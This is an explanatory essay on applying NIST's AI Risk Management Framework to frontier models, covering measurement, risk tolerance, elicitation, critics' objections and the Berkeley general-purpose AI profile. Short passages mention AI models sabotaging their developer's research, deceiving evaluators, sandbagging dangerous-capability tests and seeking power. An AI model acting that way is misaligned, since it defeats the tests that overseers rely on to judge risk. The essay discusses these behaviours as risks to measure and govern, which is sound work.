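# Applying NIST's AI risk measurement guidance to frontier models

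## What the framework asks developers to measure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. It also publishes voluntary guidance for companies on subjects such as cybersecurity and privacy. On January 26, 2023, it released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which grew out of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so a bank with a credit-scoring program and a company whose chatbot has a billion users start from the same text.

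Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are hard to fit into NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Nobody can list all their uses in advance, and for some of the worst feared harms, such as help with a biological weapon, there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate frequency. A developer applying the AI RMF to these models needs tests it can use to decide, for example, whether to release a model or add safeguards first. This requires a method of testing, a limit to compare the result against, a rule for how much evidence is enough, and a person or body with the power to act on the result. NIST deliberately leaves most of this to the developer.

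The central part of the framework, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing, assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers responding to them, including deciding whether to go ahead at all. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are numbered outcomes such as Measure 2.6 on safety. There are 72 subcategories, 22 of them under Measure. NIST warns that the subcategories are not a checklist. Organizations may choose among them and, once some governance is in place, carry out the functions in any order.

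This looseness dates back to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), which listed "non-prescriptive" among the attributes NIST wanted the framework to have, meaning that it would offer a catalog of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. Critics think this goes too far for frontier models. But in the same list, NIST wrote that the framework should provide metrics for the aspects of AI risk that sectors have in common. The 2023 Core mentions kinds of metrics, such as response times when a system fails, but doesn't define any.

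### The Measure function

The Measure function has four categories. An organization chooses its methods and metrics under Measure 1, evaluates the system under Measure 2, tracks risks over time under Measure 3, and checks whether its measurements work under Measure 4. NIST refers to all the ways of checking a system as TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. By the end of the function, the organization should have "objective, repeatable, or scalable" TEVV processes in place and documented. Because NIST wrote "or" rather than "and", a literal reading would accept a repeatable test that relies on subjective judgment.

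Measurement starts with Measure 1.1, under which the organization selects metrics for the risks it found under Map, beginning with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. NIST's online companion to the framework, the Playbook, suggests actions for the subcategories. Its section on this function, *Measure*, adds that the organization should justify each decision not to measure something and record the metrics it considered but did not use. The option to document a risk instead of measuring it is useful to frontier developers, since good tests do not exist for everything. A company with no way to test whether its model would quietly sabotage the company's own research can write that down and still satisfy Measure 1.1. However, the gap does not delay the release. The closest thing to a follow-up is Measure 3.2, under which the organization considers ways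 to track risks that current techniques can hardly assess.

In Measure 1.3, NIST wants regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a second team in the same company is enough. Companies are to consult outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the amount of outside scrutiny depends on how much risk the company is willing to take. In the Playbook, NIST goes a little further and suggests that organizations check whether their testers have the independence, resources and stature to do the job.

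Measure 2 is the largest category, with 13 subcategories. Seven of them (2.5 to 2.11) follow NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity, safety, security, privacy and fairness. Subcategories 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.13 matter most for frontier models.

Under Measure 2.3, the organization demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of its deployment. This instruction is clear for a program that sorts X-rays in one hospital, but a general-purpose model has no single deployment setting, and the people most likely to cause serious harm with it will not use it in the ordinary way. They will try many prompts, connect the model to other software and run it repeatedly. Evaluators therefore use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do in a test, a practice they call elicitation. A model that fails a hacking exercise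 on one try with a bare prompt might pass it with access to a command line and fifty tries. For misuse, "similar conditions" presumably means testing with at least as much effort as a capable attacker would make. NIST has no subcategory on elicitation in this sense, so the developer has to interpret Measure 2.3 as including it.

Under Measure 2.5, the developer shows that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far results generalize beyond the conditions in which it developed the technology. In the Playbook, NIST breaks validity into parts. To illustrate them, suppose a developer gives its model a multiple-choice exam in virology and the model scores 90%.

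- Construct validity is whether the test measures the concept it claims to measure. The exam measures knowledge of virology. Whether it also measures the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work is doubtful.
- Internal validity is whether something else explains the result. The model may have seen the questions in training.
- External validity is whether the result holds elsewhere, for instance in another language or after a customer has trained the model further.

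NIST also suggests reporting variance, using confidence intervals or bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results to see how much the score changes). This is standard advice from statistics and the social sciences, and it applies to frontier models with little change. NIST doesn't specify how narrow an interval should be.

Under Measure 2.6, the subcategory on safety, the organization regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified under Map. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely, particularly when someone operates it beyond the limits of its knowledge. Measure 2.6 is the only one of the 22 Measure subcategories that sets a limit a result must not exceed. For privacy (Measure 2.10), by comparison, the organization only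 has to examine and document the risk, however large the risk is.

Finally, under Measure 2.13, the organization evaluates whether its own TEVV metrics and processes are effective. This matters a good deal for frontier models because a reassuring result on a dangerous-capability test has at least two explanations: the model lacks the capability, or the test failed to elicit it. Only a check on the test can distinguish them. For example, the organization could give the evaluators a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they find it.

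### From the organization's tolerance to the test

Measure 2.6 refers to "the risk tolerance" as though it were already there. To see where it comes from, one has to go back to Map and then follow the thread forward:

1. Under Map 1.5, the organization determines its risk tolerances and documents them.
2. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified.
3. Under Measure 1.1, it chooses metrics for those risks.
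4. Under Measure 2.6, it demonstrates that the risk left over is within the tolerance from step 1.
5. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether development or deployment should proceed.

The same organization acts at every step. Under Govern 2.3, its executive leadership takes responsibility for the decisions, so in NIST's framework the developer's management decides.

For example, suppose two companies have similar models, and each estimates a 1-in-300 chance per year that someone will use its model in a cyberattack that does more than a billion dollars of damage. The first company has set a written tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per year for events of that size, and the second has set one of 1 in 100. To follow the framework, the first company must hold its model back or improve its safeguards, but the second may release its model.

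NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Laws, industry norms and policymakers may influence the level. An organization should follow its sector's established guidelines where they exist, and where they don't it "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST gives no test of what is reasonable. NIST also concedes that, until people work out how to specify tolerances for AI, a framework of this kind may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts. Frontier models seem a plausible example, although NIST does not name any.

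An organization also has to choose the units for its risk tolerance. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but doesn't specify how to combine the two. The obvious way is to multiply them, in which case a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 100 expected deaths a year, the same as a product that kills 100 people every year. Many people would find the first much worse, or at least different in kind, and an organization may weight it accordingly and still follow NIST's definition. In its 2021 concept paper, NIST singled out low-probability, high-consequence effects and "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems" for special emphasis, but no subcategory of Measure covers either.

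People state limits on frontier models in two ways. A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, like the 1 in 1,000 above. A capability threshold sets a limit on what a model can do, for example "can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without help", and reaching it triggers safeguards or a halt. Capability thresholds are far easier to test. But Measure 2.6 is about residual risk, so a developer who relies on a capability threshold must also explain why a model below it leaves the probability and severity of harm within what the company tolerates.

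NIST defines "residual risk" in two ways. In *Framing Risk*, it follows an international standard and defines the term as the risk remaining after treatment. In the Core, under Manage 1.4, it defines the term as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with malware, the 5% that get through are clearly part of the risk remaining after treatment. Whether they count as "unmitigated" is arguable, because the developer did mitigate that risk, only incompletely. The first definition is the sensible one for Measure 2.6. The second also requires every risk to be on a common scale so that they can be summed, and nobody has such a scale for privacy violations and pandemics.

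### Measurement difficulties and the instruction to stop

The estimate of the risk, the other half of the comparison, is no more certain. NIST names a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" as one challenge, and warns that metrics can be oversimplified, that people can game them, and that organizations may come to rely on them in unexpected ways. It also notes that failure to measure a risk shows neither that the risk is high nor that it is low, a point that is easy to forget in arguments about frontier models.

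Several other difficulties on NIST's list apply especially to frontier models. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in actual use. Risks can lie dormant at one stage of a system's life and grow later, and the company that builds a model sees different risks from the company that puts it into a product. Opaque systems are harder to assess. Where AI augments or replaces human work, measurement requires a human baseline, which NIST calls difficult to systematize because AI systems do tasks differently from people. The baseline matters for misuse because the concern is often uplift, meaning how much better people with a model's help do a task than people without it. Without a comparison group, an evaluator can't tell whether a model's impressive answer about chemistry offers more than a reader could find in a library.

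NIST says that when a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, the organization should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner" until it can keep the risks under control. Its examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, where severe harms are actually occurring, or where "catastrophic risks are present". Stopping development as well as deployment matters because a frontier model can do damage inside the company that is training it.

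The framework is voluntary, and its wording is no stronger than "should". The instruction is clear enough if harm is already occurring, but frontier developers would have to interpret the phrase about catastrophic risks, which can be read in very different ways. A 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is in some sense "present", and on that reading few frontier developers could continue. On a laxer reading, a risk is present only when it is likely. NIST does not choose between these readings, so the decision depends on what the organization finds unacceptable, which is the tolerance it set under Map 1.5.

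### One entry from the Playbook

Since the Core contains only outcomes, a developer looking for specific actions would turn to the Playbook, which is also voluntary. Its entry for Measure 2.6 has an explanation, followed by a list of suggested actions and questions to document, and then references. NIST has also published the Generative AI Profile (July 2024), a companion document with actions for generative models.

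NIST suggests that organizations measure performance thoroughly in both development and deployment, starting with test data and simulations before any testing in production. They should stress-test the system under likely scenarios, such as high load or a gradual change in the data it receives, and then beyond its known limits, with advice from experts in the field. They should also recreate the conditions of past incidents and near-misses. NIST recommends chaos engineering, a software industry practice in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. It also suggests that organizations document the range of conditions under which the system failed safely and try to widen that range over time. They should rehearse their incident plans, time the response, and collect safety statistics such as incident response times, system downtime and injuries. They should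 compare all these results with their risk tolerances "on an on-going basis".

These suggestions are useful for testing a system such as a warehouse robot. NIST opens the entry with transportation, manufacturing and security, where a failure can hurt people or damage property. The suggestions fit frontier models less well, because a chatbot can do what a user wants and explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen without going down or drifting out of range. Measure 2.7, the entry on security, is more relevant to that sort of risk. It suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose, and metrics such as "time-to-bypass", which in this setting could be the time that attackers need to get around a safeguard.

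Developers would most want help with the final comparison, but NIST does not explain how to convert downtime or a count of successful attacks into a probability and a severity to compare with a risk tolerance. The suggested actions produce evidence, sometimes a lot of it, but developers must decide for themselves whether it shows that the risk is tolerable.

### New names and an unfinished revision

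NIST also houses a small centre for testing advanced AI. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST does not task it with setting a risk tolerance for developers. ABC News (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported that the centre had $10 million a year in funding and no permanent leader.

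The White House's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The attorney Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some agencies still write "AI". In government texts of this period, "SI" applies to AI systems of any capability, including spam filters. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and keeps its old publication date, but its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

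NIST is revising the framework and will revise the Playbook afterwards, according to a notice on its website. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed this revision among its tasks in a March 2026 presentation. No revised draft seems to have come out by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains current.

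NIST will probably change Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, may also be at risk. NIST could change more than the Action Plan requires, but nothing in the Plan's order concerns risk tolerance, the choice of metrics or the demonstration of safety under Measure 2.6.

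## Why critics say the guidance is too open for frontier models

Suppose two developers test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. Each has set a capability threshold of 40 solved tasks, which it has already tied to a tolerable level of risk. The first developer allows one attempt per task with basic tools, and the model solves 31. The second allows ten attempts with better tools, and the model solves 58. Both document their tests, as NIST asks under Measure. The first developer may deploy the model, but the second has to hold it back or add safeguards, even though it tested the same model more thoroughly.

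This can happen without either developer making a mistake or cheating. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Real attackers can usually try again, so the ten-attempt score is probably the better guide to misuse.

If two developers score a model at 58 but set different tolerances, the one with a limit of 40 has to hold it back, while the one with a limit of 70 may deploy it.

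Or suppose both companies record 31 successes on the 100 tasks, with a limit of 40, and treat the tasks as a random sample of the hacking tasks they could have set. The 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is about 23% to 41%, and the 90% interval is about 24% to 39%. A company that requires the whole 95% interval to be below its limit can't deploy the model, but one that uses the 90% interval can.

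Critics have made a complaint that matches each of these cases. They say NIST leaves the method open, sets no threshold, and doesn't say how much evidence is enough. They also complain that NIST assumes a known context of use, which a general-purpose model lacks. That problem doesn't show up in the example because it starts with a list of hacking tasks.

### The missing threshold

The engineer Saparning (2026) writes in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that NIST "does not specify thresholds, decision rules, or outcomes", so an organization can comply fully and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The complaint predates version 1.0. In its 2022 comments on the second draft, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all. It also wanted NIST to address the profit motive, which gives companies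 a reason to set a high risk tolerance for products they hope to sell.

The defence is that NIST wrote one document for every sector, and a limit of 40 hacking tasks is irrelevant to a bank. NIST calls tolerance "highly contextual and application and use-case specific" and expects it to change as systems and norms do. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) similarly presents the focus on outcomes as a way to keep the guidance applicable as the technology changes. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) also sees merit in this focus because it lets organizations that use AI keep authority over their own risks. A hospital, for instance, can set a stricter limit than the company that supplies its model.

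This is a good reason to leave a number for risk tolerance out of the AI RMF itself, but a weaker reason to let a frontier developer choose that number. NIST defines risk tolerance as readiness to *bear* a risk, and a warehouse that tolerates more downtime bears most of the loss itself. If a model helps a criminal shut down a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the developer.

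Regulators could set the limit instead, and NIST allows for that. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 nations and the EU announced that they intended to do the same. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers a possible model for such limits by adding acceptable levels of risk to the step that corresponds to Measure. It uses different units for different dangers, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and casualties for biological risks.

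Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, made a more modest request, writing in a personal capacity. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) asked NIST to recommend that developers decide in advance which test results would show an unacceptable risk without added safeguards. They also wanted developers to estimate the risk itself and compare it with a preset threshold. They pointed to nuclear power, where operators follow a long list of concrete rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year.

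Their example for AI is a developer that would deploy a model only if it raised the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. Even this threshold is ambiguous, because the 0.1% could be an absolute or a relative increase. If the chance was 1% to begin with, an increase of 0.1 percentage points takes it to 1.1%, but a relative increase of 0.1% takes it only to 1.001%. The absolute reading allows a hundred times as much added risk.

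Under this proposal, the developer may still choose its own risk limit, but it can't raise that limit from 40 to 70 after seeing a score of 58. Nothing in the AI RMF prevents that, because the order of its functions is flexible. A rule requiring a written limit before measurement would suit a bank as well as a frontier developer, and it would take no power away from regulators. This part of the objection holds, and NIST has partly conceded it by listing guidance on developing "reasonable risk tolerances" among the top priorities in its roadmap for the framework.

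The guidance's openness also matters more when laws rely on the framework. Colorado's original AI Act recognized the framework as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Under the original law, a company could have cited guidance that sets no threshold as evidence that it had been careful.

### The open method

Real developers differ much as the invented ones do. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, compares how companies report results on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. OpenAI counts an exercise as solved if the model succeeds within 12 attempts, and calculates this from 16 runs. Anthropic reports its score with extended thinking turned on, which lets the model reason more before it answers. The paper accepts such figures as upper bounds for judging risk, but objects that the companies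 omit details needed to reproduce them, such as the budget for each task. It also argues that it makes no sense to plot them beside a score from one attempt on a fixed budget.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied how much such choices matter. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use far more tokens than usual (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Ten models worked on 71 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving when they reached that cap, so even their scores at that point are only lower bounds on what they can do.

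On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the token budget from the typical 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. When models could submit repeatedly, their best answers scored about 17 points higher on average than their first. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a much larger budget added almost nothing. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a weak test by adding a standard number of points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar result from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which found that on certain tasks, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version.

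*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists properties that a good risk metric should have. One is reliability, which means that the value should stay the same if the system does, no matter who measures it. "Tasks solved out of 100" is not reliable unless the developer also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the budget.

Other critics ask for more. *CORTEX* (2025) calls the framework "fundamentally descriptive" and criticizes NIST for prescribing no way to aggregate risks or compute a composite score. That complaint is accurate, although the paper's account of the framework isn't reliable (it lists five functions, including "Monitor" and "Document", and leaves out Govern). But a composite score wouldn't have helped the two developers, because they disagree about a single number that would go into it.

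The best argument for leaving the method open is that no available method is good enough to require. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research counted more than 70 metrics for fairness alone. They contrast AI with refrigerators, for which US law sets maximum energy use by capacity, supported by tests and labels that took decades to develop. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, are newer still. Institutes from nine governments and bodies, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, ran a joint exercise on testing agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the exercise's lessons about method ahead of its results. Public test sets were so scarce that the testers had to adapt some tasks written for chatbots.

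Fixing a test method too early also makes it easier to game. If NIST named 100 public hacking tasks as the official test, a developer could train its model to refuse those tasks without removing the underlying skill. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, told NIST that developers of generative AI already tended to overlook its warnings about poor metrics in their rush to deploy automated tests. It also described a tension between standard tests, which let people compare systems, and tests tailored to one system, which may capture more of the harm it could do. NIST still leans toward tailoring. A draft from August 2026 helps organizations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

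The case against one official hacking test is strong, but an open method can also be gamed, and with less effort. A developer with a tolerance of 40 that gets 31 on its first run has a strong incentive to stop there. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, stating the other choices explicitly, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. This falls between a fixed test and no rule at all, since developers could still choose their own tasks. The remaining objection is that NIST asks developers to document their effort but sets no minimum for it.

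### How much evidence is enough

Part of this objection is statistical, as the two confidence intervals showed. Saparning proposes a scheme to address it, which scores a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approves it only if every score reaches a threshold. For uses that affect human safety, critical infrastructure or national security, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold, and missing evidence leads to refusal or human review. In the invented example, the equivalent rule would require the *upper* end of the interval to fall below 40. At 95% confidence, the developer with 31 solved tasks would then fail.

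Saparning's scheme also has gaps. A jurisdiction has to supply the thresholds, and somebody has to choose the confidence level. He defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a literal reading of his formula would make a more dangerous system easier to approve. Presumably he means higher scores to indicate less risk. Unlike NIST's guidance, though, his scheme specifies what happens when the evidence is thin.

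Statistics alone can't turn a score into an estimate of risk. Even 10,000 tasks would only make the score more precise. Schuett and colleagues concede that the mapping from test results to real-world risk is "still not clear", and that methods for estimating such risks are still being developed. They want developers to try anyway, for example by collecting estimates from experts, because they think rough estimates are informative and the techniques will improve with use.

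In NIST's defence, the right amount of evidence depends on the stakes. A shop with a customer-service chatbot shouldn't need as much evidence as a frontier developer, and a single standard would be too demanding for the shop or too lax for the developer. GovAI's researchers agree that the burden should be proportionate to a system's impact. But NIST could have made proportionality an explicit rule for evidence, saying that the worse the possible harm, the more confidence a developer needs before it deploys. That rule would fit every sector without committing anyone to an immature metric. The case for flexibility therefore weakens this objection less than the other three.

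### A model without a context

According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, Map is hard to apply to general-purpose models because it starts from what a system is for. A program that scans résumés may pose a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, but a foundation model, which other companies adapt to their own purposes, may pose an unknown risk of both. Its developer can't foresee what those companies will do with it, and further training can change the risks.

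In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) offer some evidence that the AI RMF suits narrower systems better. They had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the framework to difficult cases. Half of the cases involved a conventional model that scores loan risk, and half a language model assistant for staff who assess loans. A language model then scored the 120 responses. The framework fully fit the conventional model in all 60 responses, but the assistant in only 33 of 60. The responses plausibly reduced risk in 17 cases for the conventional model and 5 for the assistant.

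This is weak evidence about real companies, and the researchers say they weren't trying to predict how real staff would behave. The assistant also had a known job at a known business. The fit worsened because the risk depended on how staff relied on the tool, documented its output and supervised one another. The fit would presumably be even worse for a model with no fixed job, though the researchers didn't test one.

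In their simulation, responses in the senior executive's role turned the framework into useful governance in all 30 cases, compared with 3 of 30 for the system owner, who is closest to the tool but has little authority over it. A frontier developer's evaluators may be in a similar position if they can run a test but can't stop a release.

Few critics conclude that frontier models need a framework of their own. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that separate frameworks would lead to piecemeal work and missed risks. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, requested separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, but as an appendix to a common standard. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) keeps NIST's subcategories and adds to them, for instance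 by placing policies on unacceptable risk under Map 1.5.

A developer also doesn't need to list every use of a model to test for the worst ones. Schuett and colleagues recommend detailed threat models, which distinguish, for example, a lone attacker from a terrorist group or a state. A developer can design a test from a question as specific as "Could this model help a small criminal group break into a power company?" The objection is therefore weakest for the severe misuse that worries people most about frontier models. It remains strong for harms that depend on the setting, such as biased hiring or bad medical advice. The business that deploys the model is better placed to test for those harms, but it often knows little about how the developer built the model.

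### GPT-4 as an early test

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than two months after NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* compares OpenAI's account of its own process with the framework's functions. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI had applied the framework.

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 fits NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions fairly well. To map risks, OpenAI identified areas of concern. To measure them, it had more than 50 outside experts look for failures and ran quantitative tests for some problems, such as hate speech. To manage them, it trained the model on human feedback and altered the training data. Some failures remained, and OpenAI published examples, including one in which the model agreed to write a program that rated attractiveness by gender and race. The Alignment Research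 Center, which tested whether the model could gain power of its own, said that "the testing we've done so far is insufficient for many reasons".

The comparison can't show whether OpenAI's work was good enough to release GPT-4, because NIST provides no standard for "adequate". NIST suggests that organizations "regularly" evaluate the costs of failure to inform the decision to deploy, but the Federation of American Scientists asks how often that is and which costs are too high. NIST also wants developers to document a system's intended purposes and the settings in which people will use it. For GPT-4, the relevant context was "far too vast" to document except at a very abstract level. A fair objection to the comparison is that almost any process of looking for problems, testing and fixing would match NIST's functions, so the match reveals little about OpenAI. Critics make much the same point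 about the guidance, since a careful developer and a careless one could both describe their work in NIST's terms.

The Federation nonetheless sees the openness as a strength, since developers can do more than the minimum. That is true, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether a developer has done enough. The Federation's own recommendations are closer to the critics' view. It wants NIST to provide more concrete metrics and benchmarks and to build shared facilities for testing frontier systems, and it wants companies to consult the public about how much risk is acceptable. NIST's roadmap includes benchmarks, testbeds and standardized methods among its priorities, and NIST says its involvement will depend partly on available resources.

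## The Berkeley profile for developers of general-purpose AI

NIST wrote one framework for every sector and expects others to adapt it into versions it calls profiles. The writer of a profile works through NIST's functions and subcategories and decides what each one means in a particular setting, such as hiring, given that setting's risks and resources. A current profile describes how an organization manages risk now, and a target profile describes how it should. Cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology that many industries use. NIST doesn't prescribe a template, and others can write profiles too.

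Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and six colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* for companies that build the largest models. It is both a target profile and a cross-sectoral one. It covers NIST's subcategories one by one, quoting the Playbook suggestions that seem most valuable for such models and often adding new guidance. It also covers developers who never plan to let outsiders use a model, since people inside a company can misuse it too.

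The first version of the profile came out in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. Version 1.1 was the first annual update, according to *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, a news item from CITRIS, a University of California institute that took part in the work. There doesn't seem to have been a second update by early December 2026.

Much of the rewording in version 1.1 shifts the focus from finished AI systems to the models they are built on. The group also added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and more resources on red-teaming, benchmarks and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It expanded its guidance on models that might undermine their own tests, covering deception, situational awareness (a model's ability to recognize, for instance, that it is being tested) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test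 of dangerous capabilities).

The Berkeley profile left out detailed guidance on AI agents, on the grounds that the technology "remains in its early stages". PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the Berkeley center published a separate 67-page profile for agents in February 2026, with several of the same authors. A developer whose model can act on its own would now need both documents.

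### What the group puts first

NIST lets organizations choose among its 72 subcategories. The Berkeley group picks 11 and treats its guidance on them as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

- **Govern 2.1 and 4.2.** Take responsibility for the risks that the developer is best placed to assess, and report risks to customers, regulators and affected communities.
- **Map 1.1, 1.5 and 5.1.** Identify foreseeable misuse, set limits on unacceptable risk, and work out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
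- **Measure 1.1 and 3.2.** Red-team the model, and keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet.
- **Manage 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4.** Go back over all these steps before each major decision to proceed, apply controls such as staged release, and prepare to respond to unknown risks and shut the model down.

The guidance on Govern 2.1 partly answers the complaint that a general-purpose model has no context. A developer can't test its model for every hospital and bank that might use it, but it can test for risks that arise in training, which those customers can't check. The group also wants developers to consider what customers could foreseeably add to a model, such as access to software tools.

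Measure 2.6 is missing from the list, although it is the only Measure subcategory that sets a limit a result must not exceed. A developer could therefore meet the group's minimum without showing that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Manage 1.1 partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to consult its limits on unacceptable risk before going ahead with major stages of development as well as release, so the check can come before an expensive training run.

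The table compares NIST's wording with the group's guidance for three subcategories.

| Subcategory | NIST's AI RMF | The Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." | Set policies that rule out a "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes without adequate mitigation. Take account of what society regards as unacceptable. Consider a margin of safety. |
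| Measure 1.1 | Select metrics for the mapped risks, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and document what "will not — or cannot — be measured". | Don't ignore a risk because it is hard to measure. Use qualitative methods where numbers aren't feasible. Red-team for dangerous capabilities, and return to unmeasured risks later. |
| Measure 2.6 | Evaluate safety risks regularly. Demonstrate that the system is safe, that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. | Red-team the safety of the model. For frontier models, include evaluations of dangerous capabilities. |

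Under the change to Measure 1.1, a developer can no longer just write down that it cannot measure a risk. It should at least try a qualitative method, record the risk and come back to it, especially if the harm could be severe. The developer can still release the model in the meantime.

### Unacceptable risk

NIST left open how likely a catastrophe must be before its instruction to stop applies. The Berkeley profile uses the phrase "substantial probability", which suggests that a remote chance isn't enough, but it doesn't define "substantial" or "inadequately mitigated". A developer that has installed a filter against malware requests, for example, will probably consider its mitigation adequate. Under Map 1.5, the limits should cover significant, severe and catastrophic outcomes, but under Manage 1.1, where the developer decides whether to proceed, the profile mentions only catastrophic ones.

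The group allows limits based on numbers, qualitative descriptions or both. Its most specific example is qualitative. A developer could resolve not to build or deploy an AI agent if it is capable enough, for instance at manipulation or deception, to cause physical or psychological harm, and if there is also a substantial chance that it won't follow human intentions, in a way nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect. This is close to a capability threshold because it names a capability, but the group doesn't attach a test or a score to it, so two developers could disagree about whether the same agent meets the conditions.

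None of the numbers in the profile is a limit on risk. The glossary gives two amounts of training computation, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the EU's AI Act and a now-rescinded US executive order used to identify the most powerful models. The group also suggests that developers increase training computation by no more than a factor of about three before testing again. A developer going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations would pause to test at least twice. Developers still have to decide which test results would make them stop.

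For frontier models, the group recommends considering a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, as engineers do in other fields. This is good advice, and it would have changed the earlier example of two developers with a limit of 40 hacking tasks. The developer whose model solved 31 tasks seems to be nine below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 41, and the other developer got the same model to solve 58. If the first developer treated either figure as the worst plausible result, it would have no margin. The group doesn't say how wide the margin should be or how to work out the worst plausible case.

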